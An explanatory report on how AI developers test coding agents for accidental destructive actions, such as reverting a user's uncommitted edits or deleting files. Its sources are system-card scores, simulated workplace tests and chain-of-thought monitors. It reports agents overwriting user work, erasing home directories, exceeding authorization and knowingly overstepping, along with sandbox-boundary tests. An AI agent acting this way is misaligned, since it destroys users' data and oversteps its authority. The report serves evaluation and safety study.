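# System-card tests of destructive actions by coding agents

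## What a destructive action is and where developers report on it

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop to finish a software task. The user types a request in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug in an online shop. The model reads some of the code, runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next step, and repeats this until it reports that the task is complete. OpenAI's agent is Codex and Anthropic's is Claude Code. Both can run on the user's own computer, in a folder where the user is working at the same time.

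A destructive action is a command or edit that deletes, overwrites or corrupts data the user did not ask to lose. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete a gigabyte of old logs, deleting them is not a destructive action, but also deleting one page of the user's notes is.

Much of the published evidence on destructive actions comes from system cards, the documents developers publish with their models to report safety tests and known failures. For example, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and issued corrections the next day. The developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results, so a card is more like a self-assessment than an audit.

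OpenAI first reported a test for destructive actions in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), under the heading "Avoid data-destructive actions". By the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI had added the word "accidental" to the heading, which fits better because these are mistakes made while trying to help. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI notes that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots of those models and may differ slightly from the figures in earlier cards.

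### One folder and five commands

Coding agents can do this kind of damage because they use the same tools as programmers, and some of those tools delete data without a confirmation prompt. The most important is Git, a program that keeps the history of a project. Programmers make a commit, a permanent snapshot of the files, when they reach a good stopping point. A branch is a named line of commits. The working directory contains the current files on disk, and the index is where Git gathers the contents of the next commit. New files are untracked until the user adds them to Git. A project can also list files for Git to ignore, typically those that contain passwords or are produced by building the program.

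Suppose a user has been editing two files and has not committed either edit. The agent has edited a third. The folder, like most, also holds a new file and an ignored one:

```
prices.py         tracked     the user's edit, not committed
README.md         tracked     the user's edit, not committed
test_prices.py    tracked     the agent's edit, not committed
notes.txt         untracked   the user's new file
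.env              ignored     the user's passwords and settings
```

The user now types "reset the branch", probably wanting the agent to undo its own work. OpenAI gives this phrase, along with "clean the folder", as an example of a simple instruction that can mask a dangerous operation.

The literal translation into Git is `git reset --hard`. Git's *Reset Demystified* describes a reset as up to three steps, which move the branch to a chosen commit, make the index match that commit, and then make the working directory match the index. The milder forms stop after the first or second step and leave the files on disk alone, while `--hard` carries out all three. Here, with no other commit named, the branch stays where it is and all three edited files return to their last committed state, which erases both of the user's edits along with the agent's. The command does not ask for confirmation. On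 success it prints one line naming the commit the branch now points to and does not list what it overwrote, so an agent that did not check the state of the folder beforehand sees no sign that anything went wrong.

`git clean -xfd` instead deletes `notes.txt` and `.env` and leaves the three edited files as they are. The `f` flag forces the deletion, `d` extends it to folders and `x` to ignored files. According to Git's *Stashing and Cleaning*, there is often no way to get the contents back. The same chapter recommends a dry run with `-n`, which lists the files without deleting them, or `git stash --all`, which clears the folder but saves everything it removes.

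`git checkout -- test_prices.py` restores a single file, and in this folder it is the command the user wanted. The same command run on `prices.py` would erase the user's edit, just as a hard reset would. Git doesn't record who made an uncommitted change, so if the user had also typed a few lines into `test_prices.py`, the command would erase those lines along with the agent's. OpenAI's four examples of dangerous commands don't include this command, but Wizard Zines, a publisher of illustrated programming guides, puts it on a short list of Git commands that discard uncommitted work, with `git reset --hard` and `git clean`.

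`rm -rf`, a Unix command rather than a Git one, deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Run on the whole project, it deletes all five files and the hidden `.git` folder, where Git stores the commits. The user then needs a copy on another machine to recover the work. If `.git` is still there, Git can restore the three tracked files, but only as they stood at the last commit.

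`git push --force` replaces the branch on the team's shared server with the local version, leaving the user's own files unchanged. An ordinary push fails when the server has commits that the local copy lacks. Forcing it can make the server lose commits, according to Git's manual. This harms the user's colleagues, but they can usually repair the damage because whoever wrote the missing commits probably still has them and can push them again. A safer variant, `--force-with-lease`, fails if the branch on the server no longer matches the local copy's last record of it.

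### Why unsaved work is the most exposed

Commits lost from a branch are much easier to recover than an afternoon's uncommitted edits. If the agent took "reset the branch" to mean going back two commits, those commits would disappear from the branch, but Git would still have them. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* explains how to get them back. The user finds the lost commit in the reflog, a log of every position the branch has had, and creates a new branch there with one more command. Even without the reflog, the checking tool `git fsck` can find commits that no branch leads to. Git's periodic clean-up removes such commits only once they are a few months old.

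Uncommitted edits lack this protection. Git's *Undoing Things* says that almost anything committed can be recovered, but anything lost before a commit "is likely never to be seen again". There are two small exceptions. If the user had added an edit to the index, Git may still hold a copy, without its filename, and a text editor that still has the file open may be able to restore the edit with undo. Both depend on the user finding out quickly. An agent that reports the loss at once gives the user a chance to recover the work, which an agent that reports only "branch reset" does not.

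A gentler command is `git reset --keep`, which also moves a branch to an older commit but, according to Git's manual, aborts if the move would overwrite a file with local changes. In *Git*, Adam (2024) ran both `--hard` and `--keep` on a folder with an uncommitted edit to a picture, and the edit survived only under `--keep`. An agent that knows Git well enough to use `--hard` has very likely seen `--keep` too, so its difficulty is more in noticing that there is something to protect than in knowing the command.

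Two product features limit what the agent can do to files. A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files the agent's commands can change and whether they can reach the network. An approval prompt shows the user a proposed action and waits for a yes or no. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the Codex agent works without interruption inside the sandbox but has to ask before acting outside it.

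The default boundary is the project folder, which also contains the user's unsaved work. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can edit files and run commands there automatically, but the `.git` folder inside it is read-only. That should stop a hard reset, which has to rewrite the index stored in `.git`, unless the user approves running it outside the sandbox. A forced push to a server should also fail because network access is off. Neither restriction prevents the agent from running `rm -rf` on a subfolder or overwriting `prices.py` with its own version. Full-access mode has no sandbox and no approval prompts. OpenAI advises users to have no uncommitted changes when they hand over a task and to commit often, which is sound advice but protects their work only if they follow it.

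### Four causes of loss

The user sees missing data in every case, but the causes differ, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

*Overwriting a user's edits.* The agent finds changes it did not make and restores the file to the state it expected. OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits during a rollout, which is one complete run of an agent on a task, in training or in a test. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many rollouts, each is scored, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes training GPT-5-Codex this way on real coding tasks, partly to make it run a project's tests repeatedly until they pass. If the score depends only on the tests passing, a rollout that passes them scores the same whether or not it destroys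 `notes.txt`. OpenAI later changed the training to reward leaving the user's edits in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company had also added instructions to Codex's command-line program telling the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding.

An agent can act destructively by deleting more than the user asked it to. For example, a request to clear out old build files could lead the agent to run `git clean -xfd`, which removes those files but also deletes `.env`. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that the model goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

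An agent *mistakes the target* when it intends a harmless deletion but gets the path or variable wrong. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 erased some users' entire home directories in July 2026 after mishandling `$HOME`, the variable that stands for that directory. Telling an agent to ask before deleting anything important helps little when it has misidentified what it is deleting. The default sandbox helps a lot, because most of the home directory is normally outside the project folder. For overwritten edits, asking helps but the sandbox mostly does not.

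*Obeying a malicious instruction.* An attacker hides an instruction to delete data in a web page or file that the agent will read. This is prompt injection, a security problem with its own tests and defences, and it falls outside the subject of this report. People often misdate OpenAI's first published destructive-action score for GPT-5-Codex because the model's September 2025 addendum mentions data destruction. The addendum mentions it only as a possible result of prompt injection and contains no test of destructive actions. OpenAI first published the score two months later, in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card.

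### Four kinds of evidence

OpenAI tests for destructive actions with a planted-edit test, which puts user changes in the agent's workspace and checks whether they survive the task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, lists a test of destructive actions in production systems (the live systems a business runs on) separately from a replay test, in which a recorded Claude Code session restarts partway through with a new model in charge. According to *Claude Code*, a companion summary, a second model judges whether the new model's next action in the replay is destructive. Both companies also describe what their models did in real work.

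These methods mostly measure whether the damage happened. An agent that wipes out `prices.py` has failed to preserve the user's changes, whether it says so immediately or keeps quiet. Anthropic's audit of its models' behaviour comes closer to measuring honesty because it checks for destructive actions the model did not disclose.

| Evidence | Set-up | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planted edits | User changes appear in the agent's workspace during a coding task | The agent reverts or overwrites them, or takes another destructive action |
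| Simulated workplaces | The agent gets a job in an imitation of a company's systems | The agent destroys or disrupts something the job gave it no authority to touch |
| Replayed sessions | A new model continues a recorded session from a chosen point | A judging model labels what the new model does as destructive or, in OpenAI's version, as misaligned at a given severity |
| Observed use | Staff, customers or automatic monitors report on real work | Somebody notices a loss, or a monitor flags one; there is no fixed set of tasks and no pass mark |

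## Tests that put a user's edits in the agent's way

OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, to leave a user's edits alone, and built the planted-edit test to check whether the training had worked. For comparison, it also ran the test on two older models, including GPT-5-Codex, which scored 0.66. OpenAI had released GPT-5-Codex in September without a score of this kind.

### Training with a simulated user

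An agent that always works alone could reasonably treat any change it did not make as an error and restore the file. The new training discouraged that habit by adding a simulated user, which OpenAI calls a "user model", to the agent's folder during reinforcement learning.

Suppose the agent's task in the online shop from the previous section is to add a discount to `prices.py`. After it writes the code, and while it is running the tests, the simulated user changes the rounding rule in the same file, which makes one test fail. The agent opens the file to find out why and sees a rule it did not write. It can restore its earlier version of the file, which makes the test pass but erases the user's edit. It can also adapt its code to the new rule, or stop and ask. When the rollout ends, the model receives positive reinforcement if it did not revert the user's change. Over many rollouts, restoring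 the file should become less likely and the other two responses more likely.

This reward presumably comes on top of one for finishing the task, since otherwise the agent could earn it by doing nothing. OpenAI does not give the size of either reward, and different ratios would produce quite different agents. If finishing were worth 1 point and sparing the edit 0.2, a rollout that finished by overwriting the user's work would earn five times as much as one that spared the edit and got stuck. It would earn only half as much if sparing the edit were worth 2 points.

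The reward concerns only reverting the user's changes, whereas the test also covers other destructive actions, so an agent that deletes an unrelated folder should also fail the test. As OpenAI describes them, neither the reward nor the test depends on what the agent tells the user afterwards.

OpenAI kept this training for its next two coding models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes it in nearly the same words, and so does the GPT-5.3-Codex card. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added the instructions mentioned earlier, which tell the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user before it proceeds. Codex's command-line program supplies these instructions to the model along with the user's request, so OpenAI can change them without retraining the model, but a model running inside another company's program doesn't receive them. The addition suited GPT-5.3-Codex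 because OpenAI presented it as a model that users can steer while it works, and a user who is steering is more likely to be editing as well.

OpenAI does not say whether the planted-edit test uses the same data as the training, so it is unclear how closely the two resemble each other. It does give this information for some related tests. The cybersecurity tests in the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum use data that do not overlap with the training set. The prompt injection tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) come from the same data as the training, and OpenAI warns that they therefore do not show how the model would cope with new attacks. If the same program writes the conflicting edits in training and in the planted-edit test, a high score shows mainly that the model has learned to handle that program's edits. It is weaker evidence that the model can handle what real users do,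 which includes renaming files, switching branches and leaving half-finished lines in a file for a day.

### The avoidance scores

OpenAI has published avoidance scores for ten models. GPT-5.5 appears twice in the table because OpenAI reported 0.90 in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and 0.88 eleven weeks later, when it reran the model for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The GPT-5.6 family has three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

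| Model | Avoidance score | Where the score appears |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | same card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | same card |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | GPT-5.4 card, March 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | same card |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | same card |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | GPT-5.5 card, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5, rerun | 0.88 | GPT-5.6 card, July 2026 |
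| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | same card |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | same card |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | same card |

OpenAI does not give the formula. The calculations below use the natural reading, that a score of 0.75 means the agent did no damage in 75 of 100 runs. Every failure would then count the same, whether the agent lost one line of `README.md` or the whole folder.

On this reading, failures fell from 34 in 100 runs for GPT-5-Codex to 10 for GPT-5.5, then rose again with GPT-5.6. The largest change between successive models was from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex, which is also when the cautious instructions first appeared. These figures don't measure everyday failure rates, because the planted edits are meant to cause trouble. OpenAI describes them as "adversarially injected", so a score of 0.83 does not imply that Sol destroys something in 17% of ordinary sessions.

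### Undoing only the agent's own edits

A model can do well on avoidance by being reluctant to undo changes, but sometimes the user wants it to undo a lot.

Suppose the agent has worked on the shop for three hours and edited twenty files. In `test_prices.py`, its edits are a few lines away from lines the user wrote. The user then asks the agent to undo everything it did. Running `git checkout -- test_prices.py` would also remove the user's lines, so the agent has to find each of its edits in its record of the session and reverse it separately. That record may no longer be complete. Starting with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI has trained coding models to handle long sessions through compaction, which summarizes the earlier part of a session when the session no longer fits in the text the model can read at once, and the summary can easily leave out the exact list of edits.

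In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI says that destructive actions can be especially common when an agent has to revert or clean up files in a folder that users or other agents are still changing. It therefore trained the model to revert its own changes after long rollouts while protecting a simulated user's work. OpenAI calls the user's work "implicit", which probably means that nobody points it out to the agent.

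The reversion test has two scores, "perfect reversion" and "user work preserved". OpenAI defines neither, but the names suggest that the first requires the agent to remove all of its own edits and nothing else, while the second requires only that the user's edits survive. An agent that refused to undo anything would score 0 on the first and 1.0 on the second.

| Model | Avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
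|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did well on avoidance but, surprisingly, almost always failed at reversion, where its scores were lower than its predecessor's. A model too cautious to undo anything would have kept the user's work, so excessive caution can't explain these failures. If the scores are shares of runs, GPT-5.3-Codex lost some of the user's work in about 92 of 100 runs.

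GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work about equally often (0.53 and 0.57), but GPT-5.5 reverted perfectly almost three times as often (0.52, up from 0.18). If every perfect reversion also preserves the user's work, GPT-5.4 fully removed its own edits in about a third of the runs in which it preserved the user's work, and GPT-5.5 did so in about nine tenths. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as significantly better at reverting only the agent's work while respecting the user's changes, but most of the improvement was in removing the agent's own edits. The user still lost work in 43% of GPT-5.5's runs, even though the model scored 0.90 on avoidance in the same card.

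OpenAI chose long and difficult sessions for this test, so 43% is not an everyday rate either. Still, the contrast between the two tests suggests that letting an agent keep working around uncommitted edits is much safer than asking it to undo a long session. The section on destructive actions in the GPT-5.6 card has no reversion scores, so it does not show whether Sol improved on this.

### What changed with GPT-5.6

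Some of the earlier scores were measured on models given cautious instructions. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explains that it had previously tested and deployed its models with extra prompting to keep them from overwriting things, but it does not list which models. The GPT-5.3-Codex card is the first to mention such prompting. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped relying on this prompting and used training to keep avoidance high while letting the models work more autonomously.

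This is desirable because an agent that asks about every unexpected change is safe but tiresome, and people use coding agents largely to avoid supervising each step. The same card lists needless requests for confirmation among the behaviours OpenAI wants its monitors to catch, and treats them as a way of avoiding the task.

The avoidance score doesn't measure this drawback. An agent that does nothing scores a perfect 1.0 because it overwrites nothing, so inaction can make a weak model look better than a strong one. If Luna did nothing in half of its runs and behaved as usual in the rest, its avoidance score would rise from 0.73 to about 0.87, ahead of Sol.

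OpenAI now also publishes a combined score, which measures whether the model completes a difficult task correctly without overwriting anything it should have left alone. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. An agent that does nothing scores 0, and a version of Luna that did nothing half the time would score 0.16.

If the combined score counts the runs that pass both checks, subtraction divides every 100 runs into three groups:

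| Model | Task done, user's work intact | Task not done, user's work intact | User's work overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 44 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 39 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37 | 44 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32 | 41 | 27 |

Half of GPT-5.5's safe runs finished the task (0.44/0.88). The share is 53% for Sol, 46% for Terra and 44% for Luna. So a large part of each avoidance score comes from runs in which the agent did no damage but didn't finish the task. Some of those tasks may have been too hard. In others, the agent may have stopped to ask about a conflicting edit, which would often be right with a real user. OpenAI does not say whether anyone in the test answers such questions. If nobody does, stopping to ask lowers the combined score, even though the older instructions called for it.

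OpenAI calls Sol's avoidance score "slightly below" GPT-5.5's, but the gap looks larger when counted in failures. Runs that destroy something rise from 12 to 17 in 100, an increase of about two fifths. Sol completes no more tasks safely than GPT-5.5, and five fewer runs in 100 leave everything intact without finishing. That would fit Sol keeping going where GPT-5.5 gave up, but the scores can't confirm it because OpenAI does not report how many of the overwriting runs completed the task. Depending on that number, GPT-5.5's overall success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 56%, and Sol's from 44% to 61%. OpenAI's replays of real sessions do point the same way, with more severity 3 actions from Sol than from GPT-5.5.

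OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 still had the cautious prompt when the company reran it, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from removing the prompt. If GPT-5.5 still had it, the comparison with Sol favors the older model. If OpenAI removed the prompt from both, GPT-5.5's fall from 0.90 to 0.88 is the closest thing to a measurement of the prompt's effect, which was very small for that model. The 0.02 difference could also come from a newer snapshot of GPT-5.5, changes to the test, or chance.

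### How many runs

None of these cards gives the number of runs behind an avoidance score, so a reader can't tell which differences in the tables are real. OpenAI does publish sample sizes for other tests. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, for example, states that a virology test has 350 questions.

If a model avoids damage in a share *p* of *n* independent runs, its measured score typically differs from the true value by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of more than 1.96 times this value only about one time in twenty, the usual threshold for calling a difference statistically significant.

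For GPT-5.5 and Sol with 100 runs each, the calculation is

√(0.88 × 0.12/100 + 0.83 × 0.17/100) ≈ 0.050

and 1.96 times this is 0.097. The gap between the models is 0.05, only about half of what it would need to be. With 1,000 runs each, the threshold falls to 0.031 and the gap clears it easily. The crossover is at about 380 runs per model.

The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| Comparison | Difference | Threshold, *n* = 100 | Threshold, *n* = 1,000 |
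|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | +0.09 | 0.126 | 0.040 |
| Avoidance: GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex | +0.12 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| Avoidance: GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5 | +0.02 | 0.087 | 0.027 |
| Avoidance: GPT-5.5 (rerun) to GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.05 | 0.097 | 0.031 |
| User work preserved: GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +0.04 | 0.138 | 0.044 |

OpenAI's original evidence that the simulated user had helped was the rise from 0.66 to 0.75, which could easily be noise with 100 runs per model. The jump to GPT-5.3-Codex is distinguishable from noise at both sample sizes, though only just at the smaller one. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.3-Codex could be noise at both. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.5 performs better than earlier versions, which may be true, but showing it would take about 1,900 runs per model. The improvement in preserved user work between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could also be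 noise at both sample sizes.

These thresholds are approximate. If OpenAI ran each model many times on a few dozen tasks, the runs are not fully independent and the true thresholds are higher. If both models worked on the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison could detect smaller differences. OpenAI could remove most of the uncertainty by reporting the number of tasks and runs under each table.

### Training, prompting or a better model

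The cards compare successive products that differ in their underlying model, their training on coding tasks and sometimes their instructions, so even a difference in results that is certainly real does not show what caused it. To isolate the effect of training with the simulated user, OpenAI would need to train two copies of the same model, one with the simulated user and one without, and test both with and without the cautious prompt.

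GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored nine points higher than GPT-5-Codex, but GPT-5.1-Codex had already gained four of those points, and OpenAI describes the simulated-user training only for Max. Max was also built on an updated reasoning model, which may account for some of the other five points. GPT-5.2-Codex then received the same kind of training and gained one point.

GPT-5.3-Codex gained twelve points with the same kind of training plus the prompt. The timing alone suggests that the prompt mattered more than the training, but GPT-5.3-Codex was also a more capable model than its predecessor. Both scores appear in the GPT-5.4 card, and OpenAI does not say whether it gave GPT-5.2-Codex the prompt as well. If it did, the prompt can't explain the difference between the scores.

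Sol scored 0.83 without relying on such a prompt, higher than every model before GPT-5.3-Codex. So a high avoidance score does not require cautious instructions, at least for a newer model with newer training.

Comparing the three GPT-5.6 models comes closest to isolating the effect of general ability, because they belong to one generation and OpenAI describes the same approach to training for all of them. Terra scores two points lower than Sol, and Luna scores ten points lower than Sol. OpenAI observes that its larger models generally do better at completing complex tasks while avoiding edit conflicts. This is plausible, since respecting an edit made mid-task requires keeping track of two people's intentions at once.

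The reversion test shows that general ability is not enough to protect a user's edits. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex the most capable coding agent to date, yet it did worse than GPT-5.2-Codex on both reversion measures. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.4 specifically to undo its own edits, and the score for preserved user work rose from 0.08 to 0.53 in one release. GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.3-Codex in other ways too, but if those had made it more careful in general, its avoidance score should also have risen, and that score went from 0.88 to 0.86. This is the best evidence in the cards that targeted training works. It also suggests that the benefit is narrow, since training the model not to revert a user's edits during a task evidently did not teach it to preserve them during a cleanup.

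### After GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not report the test directly after the tests on images, as the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards do. Its model safety chapter ends with the image tests, and the next chapter is about prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse). There is also no avoidance, combined or reversion score in the alignment chapter or in the appendices on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and dots (OpenAI's always-on agents). The alignment chapter does include a destructive-action rate for simulated workplaces, but that test covers tasks in email, browsers and sales software, not a user's uncommitted code.

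In those chapters OpenAI gives no reason for the omission, though it does say that it retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models scored too close to the maximum for their scores to be useful for comparison. That can hardly be the reason for this omission, because the best combined score in July was 0.44.

OpenAI still uses planted edits, but now to test monitors. Since GPT-5.6, its "Destructive Actions" test has measured whether a monitor can tell from an agent's behaviour that the agent has mishandled a user's changes. In one version, the monitor sees only the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. The score rises with both the share of destructive runs the monitor catches and the share of harmless runs it correctly clears, so flagging every run does not improve the score.

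OpenAI reports that monitors did much better on this scenario with Sol than with GPT-5.5, because Sol described its planned deletions and reversions more explicitly. The company cautions that clearer descriptions make destructive behaviour easier to see but do not necessarily mean there was more of it. When an agent wrote down a plan to revert changes that were already in the folder, it had noticed them and went ahead anyway, so running `git status` first to list the uncommitted changes would not have helped much.

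In this scenario, Astra's reasoning was less informative to the monitors than Sol's, even when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. This result is about how readable Astra's reasoning is and doesn't show how often Astra overwrote the planted edits. OpenAI presumably knows how often that happened, since it has to label each run as destructive or harmless before it can score the monitor.

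In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists the company's system cards, had nothing for GPT-6.2, though it included an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and a card for GPT-6 Cyber.

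## Tests in simulated workplaces and production systems

The planted-edit test covers one user's files. Agents also work on systems that other people depend on, such as the database behind an online shop or a sales team's customer list. Developers can't safely test for destructive actions on the real systems, so Anthropic and OpenAI built imitations.

Suppose the shop's nightly sales report has failed because the disk on the database server is full. The agent has to get the report out by six in the morning, and nobody is awake to answer questions. A folder of old-looking backups takes up half the disk, and deleting it would fix the report at once. A careful agent would find out what the backups are for and look for space elsewhere, perhaps in temporary files left by the report. If it finds none, it should leave the backups alone and explain why the report is late.

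In a fully simulated version of this test, a second model simulates the server. The agent sends a command, such as one that checks the size of the backup folder. The test program passes the command to the second model, which has a description of the scenario and writes the output a real server might have printed. The agent reads the output and sends its next command. At the end, a grader judges what the agent did.

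### Anthropic's simulated production test

Anthropic built a test of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview because its main new concern about the model was reckless action in pursuit of a user's goal. Each run starts partway through a task that the agent has to finish. The task is clear but hard to complete without side effects, time is short, and the agent can't ask a human for guidance. The card describes this general pattern but does not list the individual scenarios.

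An agent can fail in two ways. A run counts as destructive if the agent exceeds its authorization and, for instance, disrupts other users or services. It counts as ineffective if the agent refuses before establishing that it faces an obstacle it can't safely get past, or gives up at the first difficulty without looking for a safe alternative. In the shop example, deleting the backups is destructive, while declaring the server too risky to touch, without having looked at the disk, is ineffective. An agent that investigates, finds no safe way to free the space and stops should pass, even though the report is still broken.

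Unlike OpenAI's avoidance score, this test fails an agent that does nothing. It is still more lenient than OpenAI's combined score, because it requires a serious and careful attempt but not a correct solution. That is probably one reason Mythos Preview passed more than 99% of its runs while no OpenAI model scored above 0.44 on the combined score.

Mythos Preview acted destructively in 0.3% of runs and was ineffective in another 0.5%. Anthropic ran the same test on three older models (Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and on an early version of Mythos Preview, but shows those results only in a chart. *Section 4a*, an online summary of that part of the card, gives the chart's figures as 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview.

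*Section 4a* gives 0.8% as the rate of destructive actions in one place, but according to its chart caption, the number combines both kinds of failure, which agrees with Anthropic's 0.3% plus 0.5%. The 25.0% for Opus 4.5 and the 8.2% are presumably totals as well. Some of Opus 4.5's failures may therefore have been cases of giving up too early, and its rate of destructive actions could be well below 25%. Anthropic did not publish the 25.0% figure when it released Opus 4.5. The contents list of the model's card, from November 2025, has no section on destructive actions, so the score seems to come from running the older model on the newer test.

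Anthropic does not give the number of runs, but if both percentages are shares of the same set, there were at least 364. That is the smallest number of runs for which the shares round to 0.3% and 0.5%, with one destructive run and two ineffective ones. With 364 runs, Opus 4.6's 8.2% would be about 30 failures, compared with three for Mythos Preview, so the improvement is almost certainly real. The destructive rate would be much less certain, because one destructive run in 364 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3% at 95% confidence.

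### The test after Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), which summarizes the company's system cards, describes the same test as part of the assessment of Claude Opus 4.7. In that version of the test, Opus 4.6 wrote the simulated tool results. The summary reports how often Opus 4.7 noticed that it was in a test but not how often it failed.

The next cards cover destructive actions in more general terms. The contents lists of the Opus 4.8 card, from May 2026, and the Sonnet 5 card, from June 2026, have no section on simulated production, though the Opus 4.8 list has one on overeager behaviour when the model operates a graphical interface. In the Opus 4.8 card's summary, Anthropic says that reckless and destructive actions fell significantly compared with the two previous Opus models, and that milder cases still appeared when its own staff used the model. For Mythos 5, Anthropic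 reports that the model sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that its internal workings indicate it is aware of overstepping at the time.

Phrases like "significantly reduced" are hard to compare across cards, and an overall verdict can hide a specific weakness. In its summary for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly level with Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Mythos Preview's. When Anthropic later investigated incidents involving its models during cybersecurity tests, it found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on evaluations of the behaviours behind them, including recklessness and a willingness to probe boundaries. Readers of the summary alone would not have expected this. If every card gave a separate rate for destructive actions, readers would be less likely to miss such a weakness.

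By September 2026, Anthropic's hub summary for Opus 5.5 featured a different alignment test, in which one Claude model builds scenarios that tempt another to break out of its sandbox. Opus 5.5 tried to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic rated all of these attempts as low severity because the model only read things it should not have accessed, stopped when it met a stronger barrier and clearly reported what it had done. By that description, none of the attempts destroyed anything, so the higher rate than Mythos Preview's 0.3% does not show that the newer model is more destructive.

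### OpenAI's office tasks

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, includes a test in a simulated office, where the agent works in applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately tricky, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. For example, a sales manager might ask the agent to delete a duplicate customer record when the system holds three records with nearly the same name, two for the same branch and one for another. To do this safely, the agent would open and compare all three before deleting anything.

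OpenAI's test always includes a safe way to finish the job, so the result depends more on whether the agent detects the risk to the data. Anthropic's test can force the agent to choose between finishing the job and protecting the data, which puts more pressure on an agent inclined to finish.

OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the agent when to stop and get the user's approval. These are the launch results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, including the most common kind of failure for comparison:

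| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |

OpenAI has since updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

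Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of cases, but only 18.8% of its runs had any misaligned outcome, so the two percentages can't be shares of the same runs. OpenAI probably calculates each category's rate from the tasks where that outcome was possible, which means the 0.0% for destructive actions may cover only a small part of the test. OpenAI does not give the number of runs for the whole test or for any category.

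The two companies also define destructive actions differently. Anthropic includes disrupting other users or services, which OpenAI counts separately. Under Anthropic's definition, Astra's rate of destructive actions with the policy on would not be zero, because Astra disrupted a service in 0.3% of cases.

These results may reveal little about coding agents, because none of the tasks involves a code repository or a user's uncommitted edits. Office applications often keep deleted items in a trash folder, but `rm -rf` deletes files without moving them to one. GPT-5.3-Codex's results on the planted-edit and reversion tests show that careful behaviour does not always carry over even between two coding tasks, and it is probably less likely to carry over from a sales application to a terminal. Astra may well be more careful with code than Sol, but this table is weak evidence for it.

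### Asking for approval first

OpenAI's policy requires the agent to pause before actions such as sending certain messages or making purchases. OpenAI trained Astra to follow this policy and turns it on by default, so the columns with the policy are closer to what users get.

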